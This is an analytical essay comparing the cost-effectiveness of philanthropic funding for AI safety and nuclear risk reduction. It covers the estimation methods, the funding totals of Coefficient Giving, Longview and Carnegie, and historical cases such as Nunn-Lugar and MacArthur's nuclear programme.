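AI's lead shrinks from 15-fold to 2.4-fold, although neither grant has changed. Small errors could now reverse the order. If $12 million rather than $30 million were enough to cut the nuclear risk by a hundredth, nuclear work would be slightly cheaper per life. Even the 15-fold lead would be a close call by the standards of 80,000 Hours, which regards any difference below about 30-fold that way and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores about 100 times better than another.

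The same arithmetic applies to international cooperation, except that cooperation may reduce several risks at once. If $50 million of diplomacy cut both existential risks by a thousandth, it would remove 0.51 basis points of risk, or about 10 basis points per $1 billion. Nearly all of that reduction would be in AI risk, which is much larger in the example. A donor funding diplomacy to reduce existential risk would therefore need to know whether it affects AI risk at all.

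### The input nobody has measured

Forecasters have published estimates of the risks, and funders can add up much of the spending. The weakest input is the relative reduction in risk, the "hundredth" in the example. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, estimated the value of one more AI safety researcher. Hazem assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%. An online commenter had suggested 5% to 10%, and Hazem found no measurement to use instead.

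Hazem's calculation also used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which it wrongly attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose published estimate was 25%. A member of the group noticed, and Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Readers could catch this 33-fold error because the real estimate was public, but an equally large error in the 5% figure would be much harder to catch.

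To estimate directly how much the research would cut the risk, a donor has to judge whether it will yield a method that works on systems more capable than today's, whether developers will adopt that method, and whether someone else would have found it a few months later anyway. If each doubling of research cuts the risk by 5% and returns are logarithmic, $100 million cuts the risk by 1% only if it expands the total amount of research by about 15%.

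For nuclear weapons, experts have at least guessed what some policies would do. Williams and colleagues' median expert thought a secure network between nuclear-armed leaders would cut the risk by 25%. If that is right, $30 million would cut the risk by 1% if it raised the chance of such a network by four percentage points. That claim is more concrete, but a donor still has to guess how much influence money can have on several governments.

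A project could also raise the risk that its funders wanted to lower, which would make the cut negative. In the comments on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Hazem suggested accounting for this by assuming a 90% chance that doubling the research staff cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, but it would be zero if the two outcomes were equally likely, no matter how large the risk is.

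Ruhl has the same doubt even about nuclear disarmament. A country with fewer weapons might aim them at cities instead of at an enemy's missiles, so a war could kill more people. He also thinks the present balance may be one of the more stable ones. Neither point shows that disarmament is harmful, but a donor can't rule out that it would increase the risk.

### Other ways to compare grants

*Should you still use the ITN framework?* argues that a rough direct estimate of impact per dollar is often better than estimating importance, tractability and neglectedness separately. Donors can make a direct estimate in several ways. Some methods express the uncertainty about the relative reduction in risk, and others avoid it by measuring a more immediate result of the grant.

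A **simulation** replaces each single guess with a range. A computer draws a value from every range, combines them and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results for the donor. Rethink Priorities compares causes this way. The spread matters because the average can be far from the middle value. Suppose $100 million of AI safety research is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, which raises the estimate from 50 to 185 basis points per $1 billion. About 90% of that average comes from the most optimistic value, so the result depends heavily on where the modeller sets the top of the range.

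The modeller also needs to know how the inputs are related. Suppose the AI risk is equally likely to be 9% or 1%, and $100 million removes 0.2% of the risk if it is high and 1.8% of it if it is low. Multiplying the average risk (5%) by the average cut (1%) gives a reduction of 5 basis points, but the money removes only 1.8 basis points in either case. A model that draws the two inputs independently will overstate the benefit if research helps least when AI is most dangerous.

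Averaging the cost per life across possible outcomes causes another error. Suppose a $10 million grant is equally likely to save 10 lives or 10,000. The cost per life is either $1 million or $1,000, which averages to about $500,000. But the grant saves 5,005 lives in expectation, so the cost per expected life saved is about $2,000.

**Basis points per $1 billion** puts every grant that affects existential risk on one scale. A donor still has to estimate the proportion by which a grant would reduce the risk, and a war that kills a billion people counts for almost nothing if humanity recovers. Converting basis points into lives requires further assumptions. *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* calculates that one basis point is worth 800,000 lives if only the 8 billion people alive today count, and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives under its highest estimate of how many morally valuable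 beings the future could hold.

Economists can also put a dollar value on reducing risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, so avoiding one basis point is worth $1,000. If the same value applied to 8 billion people, a basis point would be worth $8 trillion. In the worked example, a basis point costs $20 million through AI safety and $300 million through nuclear work, so both would be worth far more than they cost. This valuation helps show whether society should spend more on these risks, but it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

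An evaluator can measure how much research a grant produces in **quality-adjusted research years**. One such year is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance. Work by a more able researcher, or on a more relevant topic, counts for more. To assess a training course, the evaluator estimates how much research its students will do with and without the course, then divides the difference by the cost. Within a few years, the evaluator can check some of the inputs, such as how many students stayed in the field.

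The weights for ability and relevance are still matters of judgement, and so is timing. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, one year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now. That favours grants to working scientists over grants to students. Someone who expects research to become more useful as AI advances would favour students instead. The unit also doesn't count work by diplomats, officials or weapons inspectors. To compare a research grant with a nuclear one, a donor would need to know how much risk a research year removes, and that number is still missing.

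A decision forecast is a pair of probabilities for one outcome, with the grant and without it. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of adopting a research group's verification method if a donor gives nothing, and 40% if the donor gives $500,000. The grant adds ten percentage points, so each expected adoption costs $5 million. Donors can use the same calculation for technical research, nuclear policy and diplomacy.

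The forecaster has to estimate the chance of a chosen outcome both with the grant and without it. Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones can mislead, because careful donors choose promising projects, which would succeed more often even if the money made no difference. The forecast without the grant also has to allow for other donors funding the project instead. Even perfect forecasts would not show how much the outcome reduces risk. An AI company's use of a safety test and a government's use of a verification method may reduce risk by very different amounts, and a project can look good because someone chose an outcome that money easily affects.

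Founders Pledge uses **impact multipliers** to rank options when it can't estimate how many lives a dollar saves. Ruhl defines them as features of the world that make one funding opportunity more effective than another. In global health, for example, a dollar does more for someone in extreme poverty than for someone in a rich country, so focusing on the poorest people is a large multiplier. A donor can combine several multipliers to narrow the choice without estimating the absolute impact of any option.

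Ruhl's nuclear example compares a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people with an all-out war that kills a billion. All else equal, preventing the war is 10,000 times more valuable. But if the attack were 100 times more likely than the war and 10 times easier to prevent, preventing the war would be only 10 times more valuable. Ruhl also suggests that donors consider which rivalries are most likely to lead to war, and use arsenal size and military spending as rough measures of how bad each war could be. He warns against relying on those measures alone, because a country may buy nuclear weapons to save money on conventional forces.

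Multipliers work best for comparing options within a cause, because those options share most of their unknowns. For example, two nuclear dialogues may both depend on whether officials listen to outside experts. Uncertainty about that partly cancels when a donor compares the two dialogues, but not when the donor compares a dialogue with an AI experiment.

### Pulling estimates towards a prior

The $25 per life in the worked example is 1/160 of the $4,000 that Hazem uses for GiveWell's top charities. A donor who got such a result from real guesses should suspect the guesses. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues for this caution even when an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The donor should combine the estimate with a prior, a belief about how much good such grants usually do, and give less weight to a less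 reliable estimate.

GiveWell illustrates the idea with a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the overall average, which was 3.66 stars. A new beer with one five-star review therefore scores about 3.8 stars, while one with 100 five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

For grants, GiveWell assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves. The adjusted value is then an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance, a measure of how widely the values spread:

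adjusted value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a grant's value at 10. The adjusted value is 5 if the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.1 if it has a standard deviation of 10. When the error's standard deviation equals the estimate X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so an estimate of 1,000 gives a lower adjusted value than an estimate of 10.

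The adjustment can reverse a ranking when one estimate is more reliable than the other. With the same prior, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 becomes 1, which is higher than the claim of 10 that shrank to 0.1. The adjustment can also narrow a gap without reversing it. Suppose a donor initially thinks that AI and nuclear grants are about equally good, give or take a factor of 3, and the 15 to 1 estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10. Because these errors multiply, the donor applies the formula to logarithms, and the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1.

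Using bell curves may overstate the adjustment. If the value of grants varies over many orders of magnitude, a small chance of an enormous benefit can keep the average high even after the median has fallen. A donor who suspects that a few AI safety projects matter enormously therefore has some reason to resist the full discount. GiveWell itself trusted its intuitions more than the formula and thought that donors could rarely calculate the adjustment explicitly.

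GiveWell also had no simple rule for choosing a prior. For a charity that treats children for intestinal worms, the right comparison could be other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities, and nobody had good averages for any of them. The choice matters. GiveWell believed that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the beer site started giving its average less weight. In its general advice on charities, GiveWell starts by assuming that a charity falls far short of what it promises donors.

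Donors concerned with catastrophes have even less evidence for setting a prior. For treaty work, they could look at earlier arms control agreements, and anyone who shares Greenwood's doubts about those would start with a low prior. Technical AI safety research is too young to have a long record, so its prior has to come from other kinds of research. A donor who compares it with medicine will discount the same estimate by a different amount than one who compares it with fields that spent decades on a problem without solving it.

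## How much money does each cause receive, and how do donors divide it?

Neglectedness is the only one of the three factors in the product formula that a donor can partly look up. Private funders gave AI safety roughly $550 million in 2025, while nuclear work receives about $30 million a year. Berger set nuclear weapons aside in 2014 because they already attracted more philanthropy, but given these figures, that reason no longer favours AI.

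### Nuclear funding since MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation used to be the largest private funder of nuclear security. It announced in February 2021 that it would leave the field, according to its *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*. Between 2020 and 2023 it gave over $30 million in closing grants, partly to support core organisations while they looked for other funders.

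Estimates of the loss vary widely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger* put MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy in 2021 at nearly 60%. *Including the sorry state of nuclear security philanthropy* put it at about 32% and the field's remaining funding at $30–40 million a year. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a foundation can award several years' money at once.

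The yearly totals also suggest that MacArthur's exit was only part of the decline. Nuclear grants fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit, and to $27.2 million in 2021. These figures come from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants, and are cited in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. Ruhl later put the total after the withdrawal at about $30 million. GiveWell reported the same figure for major American foundations in 2013, so the field is now smaller after adjusting for inflation.

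In April 2025, Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor launched the nuclear consortium with up to $10.2 million. Axios's *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the money would cover two years, so it adds about $5 million a year at most. Carnegie, which was already funding the field, committed up to $4 million of the total.

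Carnegie, now the largest remaining private funder, also gave $3.2 million directly to seven organisations in October 2025 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2025) and $8.2 million to twenty more grantees in January 2026. With the consortium's first round of $5.44 million, that makes about $17 million in four months, assuming the announcements don't count any of the same money twice. That isn't enough information to estimate a new annual total, but it suggests that nuclear funding has recovered somewhat without returning to its 2018 level.

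### AI safety funding

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These figures cover technical research, security and field-building (training and recruiting people).

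The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list for people who seek or give grants, covers eleven funders. The entries total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many are best guesses from public information. The $350 million forecast for Longview, for example, comes from doubling the six-month increase in a running total on Longview's website. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gives through another.

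| Cause | Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2018 | $83.7 million | Foundation grants | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
| Nuclear | 2021 | $27.2 million | Foundation grants | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
| Nuclear | After MacArthur's withdrawal | About $30 million a year | All philanthropy | Ruhl |
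| AI safety | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's technical, security and field-building grants | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety | 2025 | About $550 million | Sum of listed funders, with some double counting | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| AI safety | 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion | Sum of listed funders, with some double counting | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calculated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450–750 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with $550 million a year later unless Coefficient Giving counted more donors or more kinds of work. All of these totals include more than technical research.

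Funding for international cooperation is harder to count. The closest figure covers all peace and security grants. In one edition of their index, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group put these at about $400 million, or 1.2% of nearly $33 billion in foundation giving. The $400 million covers 24 issues, including nuclear weapons and efforts to resolve existing conflicts, so only part of it pays for cooperation between states on global catastrophes.

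On the 2026 figures, AI safety has about 60 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear work. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the money for either cause would cut its risk by the same proportion, the risk from AI must be about 60 times the nuclear risk for the next dollar to do as much good in AI safety as in nuclear work. Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is 100 times the nuclear one, so on his figures the next dollar would do more good in AI safety. The Persuasion Tournament's forecasts put the risk of extinction from AI at only about five times the nuclear risk, in which case the next dollar would do about 12 times as much good in nuclear work. This calculation leaves out government and corporate spending.

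### Whose money counts

If governments spend $4 billion a year on diplomacy, inspections and other work that lowers nuclear risk, philanthropy provides less than 1% of the total. Losing perhaps $15 million a year from MacArthur would have cut that total by about 0.4%, so an additional dollar would do hardly more good than before. Nuclear work would also have over twice as much money as AI safety receives from philanthropy, though a fair comparison would need to include government and company spending on AI safety.

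It makes more sense to count money by whether it pays for work that a grant could replace. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to a disarmament campaign's research reported in Common Dreams' *Led by US, Nuclear-Armed Nations Spent 'Unthinkable' $119 Billion on Their Arsenals* (2026). Someone who believes deterrence prevents war might count part of that spending as risk reduction, but almost none of it pays for the work that nuclear donors fund.

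A research grant from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, is a closer case. The agency awarded $25 million over five years to a group of universities and national laboratories (NNSA, 2025). The annual $5 million is almost as much as the consortium's first round. Part of the grant pays to train future NNSA employees, which overlaps with donors' programmes to train nuclear experts, but the grant also pays for basic science that those donors would not fund.

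Donors can't replace nuclear inspectors, who need governments' permission to enter a site, but they can fund analysis for them. That analysis is more useful when the inspectorate has the money to act on it. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* also pays for unofficial talks, which may be most useful when governments are doing least, because they maintain communication when official diplomacy has stalled.

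AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so a donor who pays for such work may only save them the expense. They have less reason to fund independent checks or public data on their progress. Coefficient Giving uses this argument to explain its funding of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Governments and companies later take up other work that donors funded first. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, pioneered research on AI control, and the British government's AI Security Institute now works on it too. A donor who helps start a new field may do much more good than one who adds money after a government has taken it up.

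The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. A donor who excludes company money would have to decide whether to exclude the foundation's too, although its grants may go to the same researchers.

### How funders choose

Coefficient Giving could fund either cause but has concentrated on AI. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is more than five times the yearly total for nuclear work. It also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. It says it is moving quickly mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to grow before they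 can make good use of the money it expects from new donors.

About ten years ago, it wrote that it was holding back on nuclear work because arsenals were shrinking and other foundations were already funding the field. Since then, MacArthur has left, China has been expanding its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired with no successor under negotiation. These changes weaken the old case against nuclear grants, though a funder who gives most weight to human extinction could still prefer AI because it poses the greater extinction risk.

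Coefficient Giving argues that other donors can usually find AI grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Good Ventures declines some promising projects, including certain conservative policy groups. Some grantees want most of their money to come from other donors, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept another from Good Ventures. This advantage is greatest in policy, where a group's funders affect its credibility, and may be smaller for technical research. The estimate compares AI grants only with other AI grants and comes from an organisation that recruits donors to AI safety.

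Longview Philanthropy funds both causes. According to its *Grantmaking*, it chooses fields by their importance, their neglectedness and how quickly work can make progress. It supports AI work because AI systems may outperform people at nearly all tasks in the coming decades. It makes nuclear grants because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people at once and threaten billions more through failed harvests. Its nuclear grantmaking concentrates on wars involving the United States, Russia and China.

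Longview Philanthropy began 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, but it probably divides its money much less evenly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Longview's AI safety giving at $60 million in 2025. On the nuclear side, Longview joined in ten of the consortium's first twelve grants, which came to about $4.5 million including the other funders' shares. It also makes other nuclear grants, so these figures do not give an exact ratio.

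Longview's split also partly reflects what its donors want. People who give over $100,000 can choose between private funds focused on frontier AI, digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and nuclear weapons. Smaller donors can give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. That year it mainly funded work on AI, including talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control.

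A donation to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund may not change what its grantees receive. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that the fund often supported projects that Longview's other donors, or another funder, would have paid for anyway. In those cases, the donation frees those funders' money for other projects, so its impact depends on what they fund next. Townsend still recommended the fund, partly because Longview coordinates with other funders, although he had not checked detailed examples of that coordination. He also disclosed that his employer, Giving What We Can, had started the fund.

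Founders Pledge looks for neglected strategies within each cause. Ruhl argues that donors who do not know which nuclear strategy works best should favour those with the least funding. Most nuclear funding aims to prevent the first use of a weapon, and much less goes to stopping a war from escalating after that. He considers work on limiting escalation especially promising because the largest wars do disproportionate damage. Founders Pledge accordingly gave $400,000 to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute for work on what happens after deterrence fails. This could be a good grant even if nuclear security as a whole were well funded, but only if outsiders can influence how governments would behave in a nuclear war.

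Founders Pledge joined the consortium because most promising nuclear projects need more money than a single funder can provide, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*. A small donor may therefore achieve more by contributing to a pool than by supporting a project that remains too small to succeed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gives most of its money to work on reducing existential risk from AI. It made 89 grants totaling about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, so a large part of his agenda is policy rather than technical research. In an earlier round, the fund gave $424,000 to Global Shield, the lobbying group that Founders Pledge supports.

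Michael Dickens, an individual donor who explains his giving in public, also chose AI policy in November 2024. He was 85% confident that nuclear war posed a lower risk of extinction than AI, but he doubted that technical research would succeed in time. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion. In his rough model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research, and more than 1,000 times as cost-effective with somewhat more pessimistic inputs. Research was more cost-effective if he assumed close to an even chance that researchers would solve alignment without government intervention. Dickens had chosen policy before he built the model, and he admitted that he would have changed the model if its result had contradicted his choice.

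Dickens's reasoning conflicts with the usual rule that a dollar does more good in a neglected cause. If research helps only once total spending reaches some unknown threshold, a dollar can become more valuable as others give more, because the total gets closer to the threshold. Funders now expect to give AI safety more in a single year than Dickens thought the world would spend on alignment in total, although only part of that money pays for alignment research. On his model, this higher spending strengthens the case for funding research.

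Agreement among these funders may not be independent evidence for funding AI safety. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a field that grew up around a few institutions and shared ideas, with close ties to its major donors, and report the criticism that it is nearly a "monoculture". Coefficient Giving says that other funders can correct its blind spots, and admits that it was slow to recognise that more capable AI had made technical safety research more valuable.

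### When money is not the shortage

The next dollar does more good in a cause with less money only if someone there can use it well. In AI safety, funders have more trouble finding and checking projects than paying for them. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from spring 2026, said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depended on very few advisers. Each new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit unspent for another year.

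A commenter doubted this, because he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation, and argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a good group might have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to review its request.

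The value of an outside donor's gift depends on which explanation applies. A group that needs independent money is a strong opportunity, since Coefficient Giving cannot fill that gap. A group waiting for a review may get the money later anyway, so a gift mainly saves time, although that could matter if powerful AI is only a few years away. If the project failed to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, the donor needs a reason to disagree.

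Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done, including advice to governments in many neglected countries. Giving more money to existing groups doesn't fill these gaps. A donor who can recruit a founder may contribute more than another million dollars would, and so may a researcher willing to become one.

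Money does seem to be scarce in nuclear security. According to Longview Philanthropy, the consortium's first round drew over $68 million in promising proposals and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of that total. But "promising" is the funders' own description, and a well-designed study can still fail to influence any government. The consortium also presumably funded the projects it thought best, so the next one on its list may be weaker.

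Founders Pledge estimated that MacArthur's withdrawal would leave the nuclear field short by over $7 million after the closing grants and Longview's arrival. It then asked whether the withdrawal had put any important project at risk. If not, donors could spend the $7 million elsewhere. A long decline in funding can also drive out the people who would carry out future projects. Carnegie has warned that support for the next generation of nuclear experts has dwindled. If many leave, new money will have to pay for training before it can pay for much else.

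The consortium's second round, which offers $50,000 to $1 million per project, could provide better evidence. Decisions are expected in late 2026, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*. A donor could ask to see the strongest proposals the consortium turns down and compare them with AI projects that Coefficient Giving cannot or will not fund.

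## What has money for nuclear nonproliferation achieved?

Private money helped start the American programme that dismantled thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. This is the field's best-documented success, and senators who already wanted to act contributed a lot to it. The MacArthur Foundation's last big nuclear programme cost over $100 million and achieved much less. Its evaluators thought grantees had mostly slowed a decline.

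Bruce Lowry told Open Philanthropy (2014) that nuclear donors often succeed by preventing something, which is hard to prove. A former MacArthur grantmaker who helped give away $50 million between 2002 and 2006 described the same difficulty in American Diplomacy's *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (2010), having spent years trying to find out what the grants achieved. The most useful evidence comes from the few cases where somebody recorded the steps between a grant and a government's decision.

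### Securing Soviet weapons

Carnegie Corporation of New York started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. For years, it and the MacArthur Foundation paid for research and for meetings between American and Soviet experts. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) traces how some of that work reached Congress. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years. Brookings worked with teams at Harvard and Stanford to study how the United States and the Soviet Union could secure and reduce their weapons together.

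Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow soon after the failed coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991. He came home worried about who would control some 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money for humanitarian aid and for help with storing and dismantling the weapons. Many in Congress saw this as foreign aid to an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in mid-November.

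Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar together with three of the researchers. One of them, Ashton Carter of Harvard, had just finished a study, paid for by the foundations, of how Soviet control over nuclear weapons could break down. Carter and the senators' aides began drafting a bill the same day. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and on 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million. Several senators who had opposed the first plan changed their votes.

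According to Lugar, the Nunn-Lugar programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines by the end of 2009. It also helped remove 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012).

Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law on his own, but almost certainly not as fast. Nunn was worried before he saw Carter's study, and his staff were already working on a similar scheme. Soviet officials had also come to Washington that autumn to ask for help, and Lugar later suggested that their warnings led to the law. But a member of the Harvard team who later joined the National Security Council doubted that Congress would have known what to put in a bill without the study. The Commonwealth Club goes further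 and credits the whole approach to the Harvard and Stanford scholars.

Starting the programme sooner was valuable because the Soviet Union was collapsing, but a donor who only sped it up should claim much less credit than for the whole programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of someone stealing enough material for a bomb was 2% a year and that the programme halved it. Starting six months earlier would have cut the chance of a theft by half a percentage point. Ten years of the programme would have cut it by about ten points, or 20 times as much.

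The cost is uncertain too. The Senate's $500 million comes to 100 public dollars for each private one if only MacArthur's $5 million is counted, but that leaves out Carnegie's grants and all the earlier spending that built up the field. MacArthur alone has made more than 1,700 grants, worth over $443 million, in related areas of peace and security over three decades, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Soskis had not established how much the two foundations spent in the 1980s and 1990s, or whether the academics could have done the study with university money.

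The foundations may also have influenced the programme after the vote. Carnegie helped to pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine in March 1992, and the senators then widened the programme to include housing for displaced Soviet missile officers. Two of the researchers at Hamburg's meeting later helped to run it from the Pentagon, William Perry as secretary of defence and Carter as the assistant secretary responsible for it. Long-term support for experts can influence policy in this way, though no donor could have known in 1983 which experts would matter.

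### Unofficial talks between rivals

The Pugwash Conferences began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. In a literature review for Coefficient Giving, the historian Paul Rubinson found that philanthropists were their main backers, and thought the meetings had probably contributed significantly to international cooperation and, eventually, to disarmament. Karnofsky (2019) writes in *History of philanthropy literature review* that the conferences had a role in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

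For a grant to Pugwash to have produced either treaty, scientists had to change their minds at a meeting and persuade their own governments, which then had to act for that reason. The meetings depended on donors' money, but the effect of that money is hardest to see in the governments' decisions, because both had other reasons to sign, such as the cost of an arms race.

Fewer steps connect funding to a result in the case of North Korea. In 1991 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sponsored an American delegation's visit to Pyongyang. One member, Selig Harrison, recalled that the delegation first learned there that North Korea was producing plutonium for weapons. He went back in June 1994, when the United States and North Korea were close to war, and talked with Kim Il Sung for three hours. His hosts asked whether inviting former president Jimmy Carter would help. Harrison said it would,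 and they sent the invitation two days later. Within four months the two governments had signed a deal that stabilised their relations for several years.

Harrison's hosts had evidently thought of Carter before he arrived, so he may only have confirmed their plan. The story also comes from a paper in which Carnegie Corporation of New York celebrates its own work and the Endowment's. North Korea has nuclear weapons today, so the deal at best delayed them. A delay can be valuable during a crisis, and a visit by a few experts costs little, but a donor would still need to count the visits that achieved nothing, which are rarely written up.

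### The campaign for New START

In 2007 Nunn, Perry and two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Nunn had founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative with the media owner Ted Turner. After 2004 the organisation received nearly $4 million from Carnegie Corporation of New York, including support for a project to build on the attention the article attracted (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2011).

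The article helped persuade the Hewlett Foundation to return to nuclear security. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation that Hewlett commissioned, covers the 128 grants that followed, worth $24.7 million over seven years. Many groups in the field had been publishing reports separately, whether or not anyone in government was considering the subject. Hewlett funded more advocacy, trained grantees to communicate better and brought funders and grantees together to agree on who would do what. When New START came up for approval in 2010, the groups were able to campaign for it together.

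The evaluators considered the campaign structure a key factor in the treaty's adoption, though they thought it unlikely that Hewlett's work was the only cause. Their interviewees said passage had been far from certain. But 26 of the 35 interviewees were grantees, funders, or the foundation's own staff and advisers. These people knew the campaign best, but most also had a motive to believe it mattered. The evaluators had decided not to focus on whether Hewlett won policy changes, so their report is weak evidence of how many votes the money changed.

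The Carnegie Endowment also claims some credit for New START. Rose Gottemoeller ran its Moscow centre from 2006 to 2008 and used it to plan further arms reductions with Russians. She then became the chief American negotiator. President Obama had already made nuclear security a priority, so his administration would probably have sought a treaty without the centre. Senate approval was a bigger obstacle because it needs a two-thirds majority, so Hewlett's claim is a little stronger than the Endowment's. Both may have helped, but a donor who credits each with the whole treaty will count it twice.

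Hewlett also supported the Endowment's work on a code of conduct for companies that export nuclear power plants. Exporters from seven countries, including China and Russia, negotiated it for three years and released it in 2011. It is easier in this case to judge what would have happened without a grant, because the Endowment led the effort and no government was demanding the code. The benefit is harder to establish. ORS Impact thought the discussions had discouraged some countries from starting nuclear power programmes by showing them the cost of doing so safely, but one can only guess whether any of those countries would have gone on to make weapons material.

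### What MacArthur got for $100 million

MacArthur set a far more ambitious goal in 2015. It wanted to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons and eliminate existing stocks, starting with a more stable system of treaties by 2025 and a global agreement by 2030. It paid the consultancy ORS Impact to follow the programme. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million.

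The evaluators divided progress into three kinds: palliative gains make a decline less severe, stabilising gains prevent one, and transformative gains improve the situation. They found mostly palliative gains on treaties and diplomacy. Grantees had kept unofficial channels open, and their proposals had reached congressional staff and government officials. But the number of weapons had not changed much, and the evaluators could not link any change to the grants. They saw no clear path to either the 2025 or the 2030 goal.

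Grantees did better when a single country was already considering a decision. The evaluators linked the grantees' work to the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina, American research on submarine fuel that can't be used in bombs, possible solutions for Japan's surplus plutonium, and plans for long-term storage in Finland. These results were modest, and only some reduced the amount of dangerous material. Two wider proposals, for a treaty to stop its production worldwide and for a moratorium on highly enriched uranium in Latin America, never reached formal negotiations.

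MacArthur's timing was bad. It designed the programme while the Obama administration was holding nuclear security summits, and Donald Trump won the presidency a year later. By 2020 the United States had left three major agreements, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and Iran's nuclear programme. In 2017 MacArthur moved more money into defending existing treaties, but the evaluators noted that it did not change its methods or expected results.

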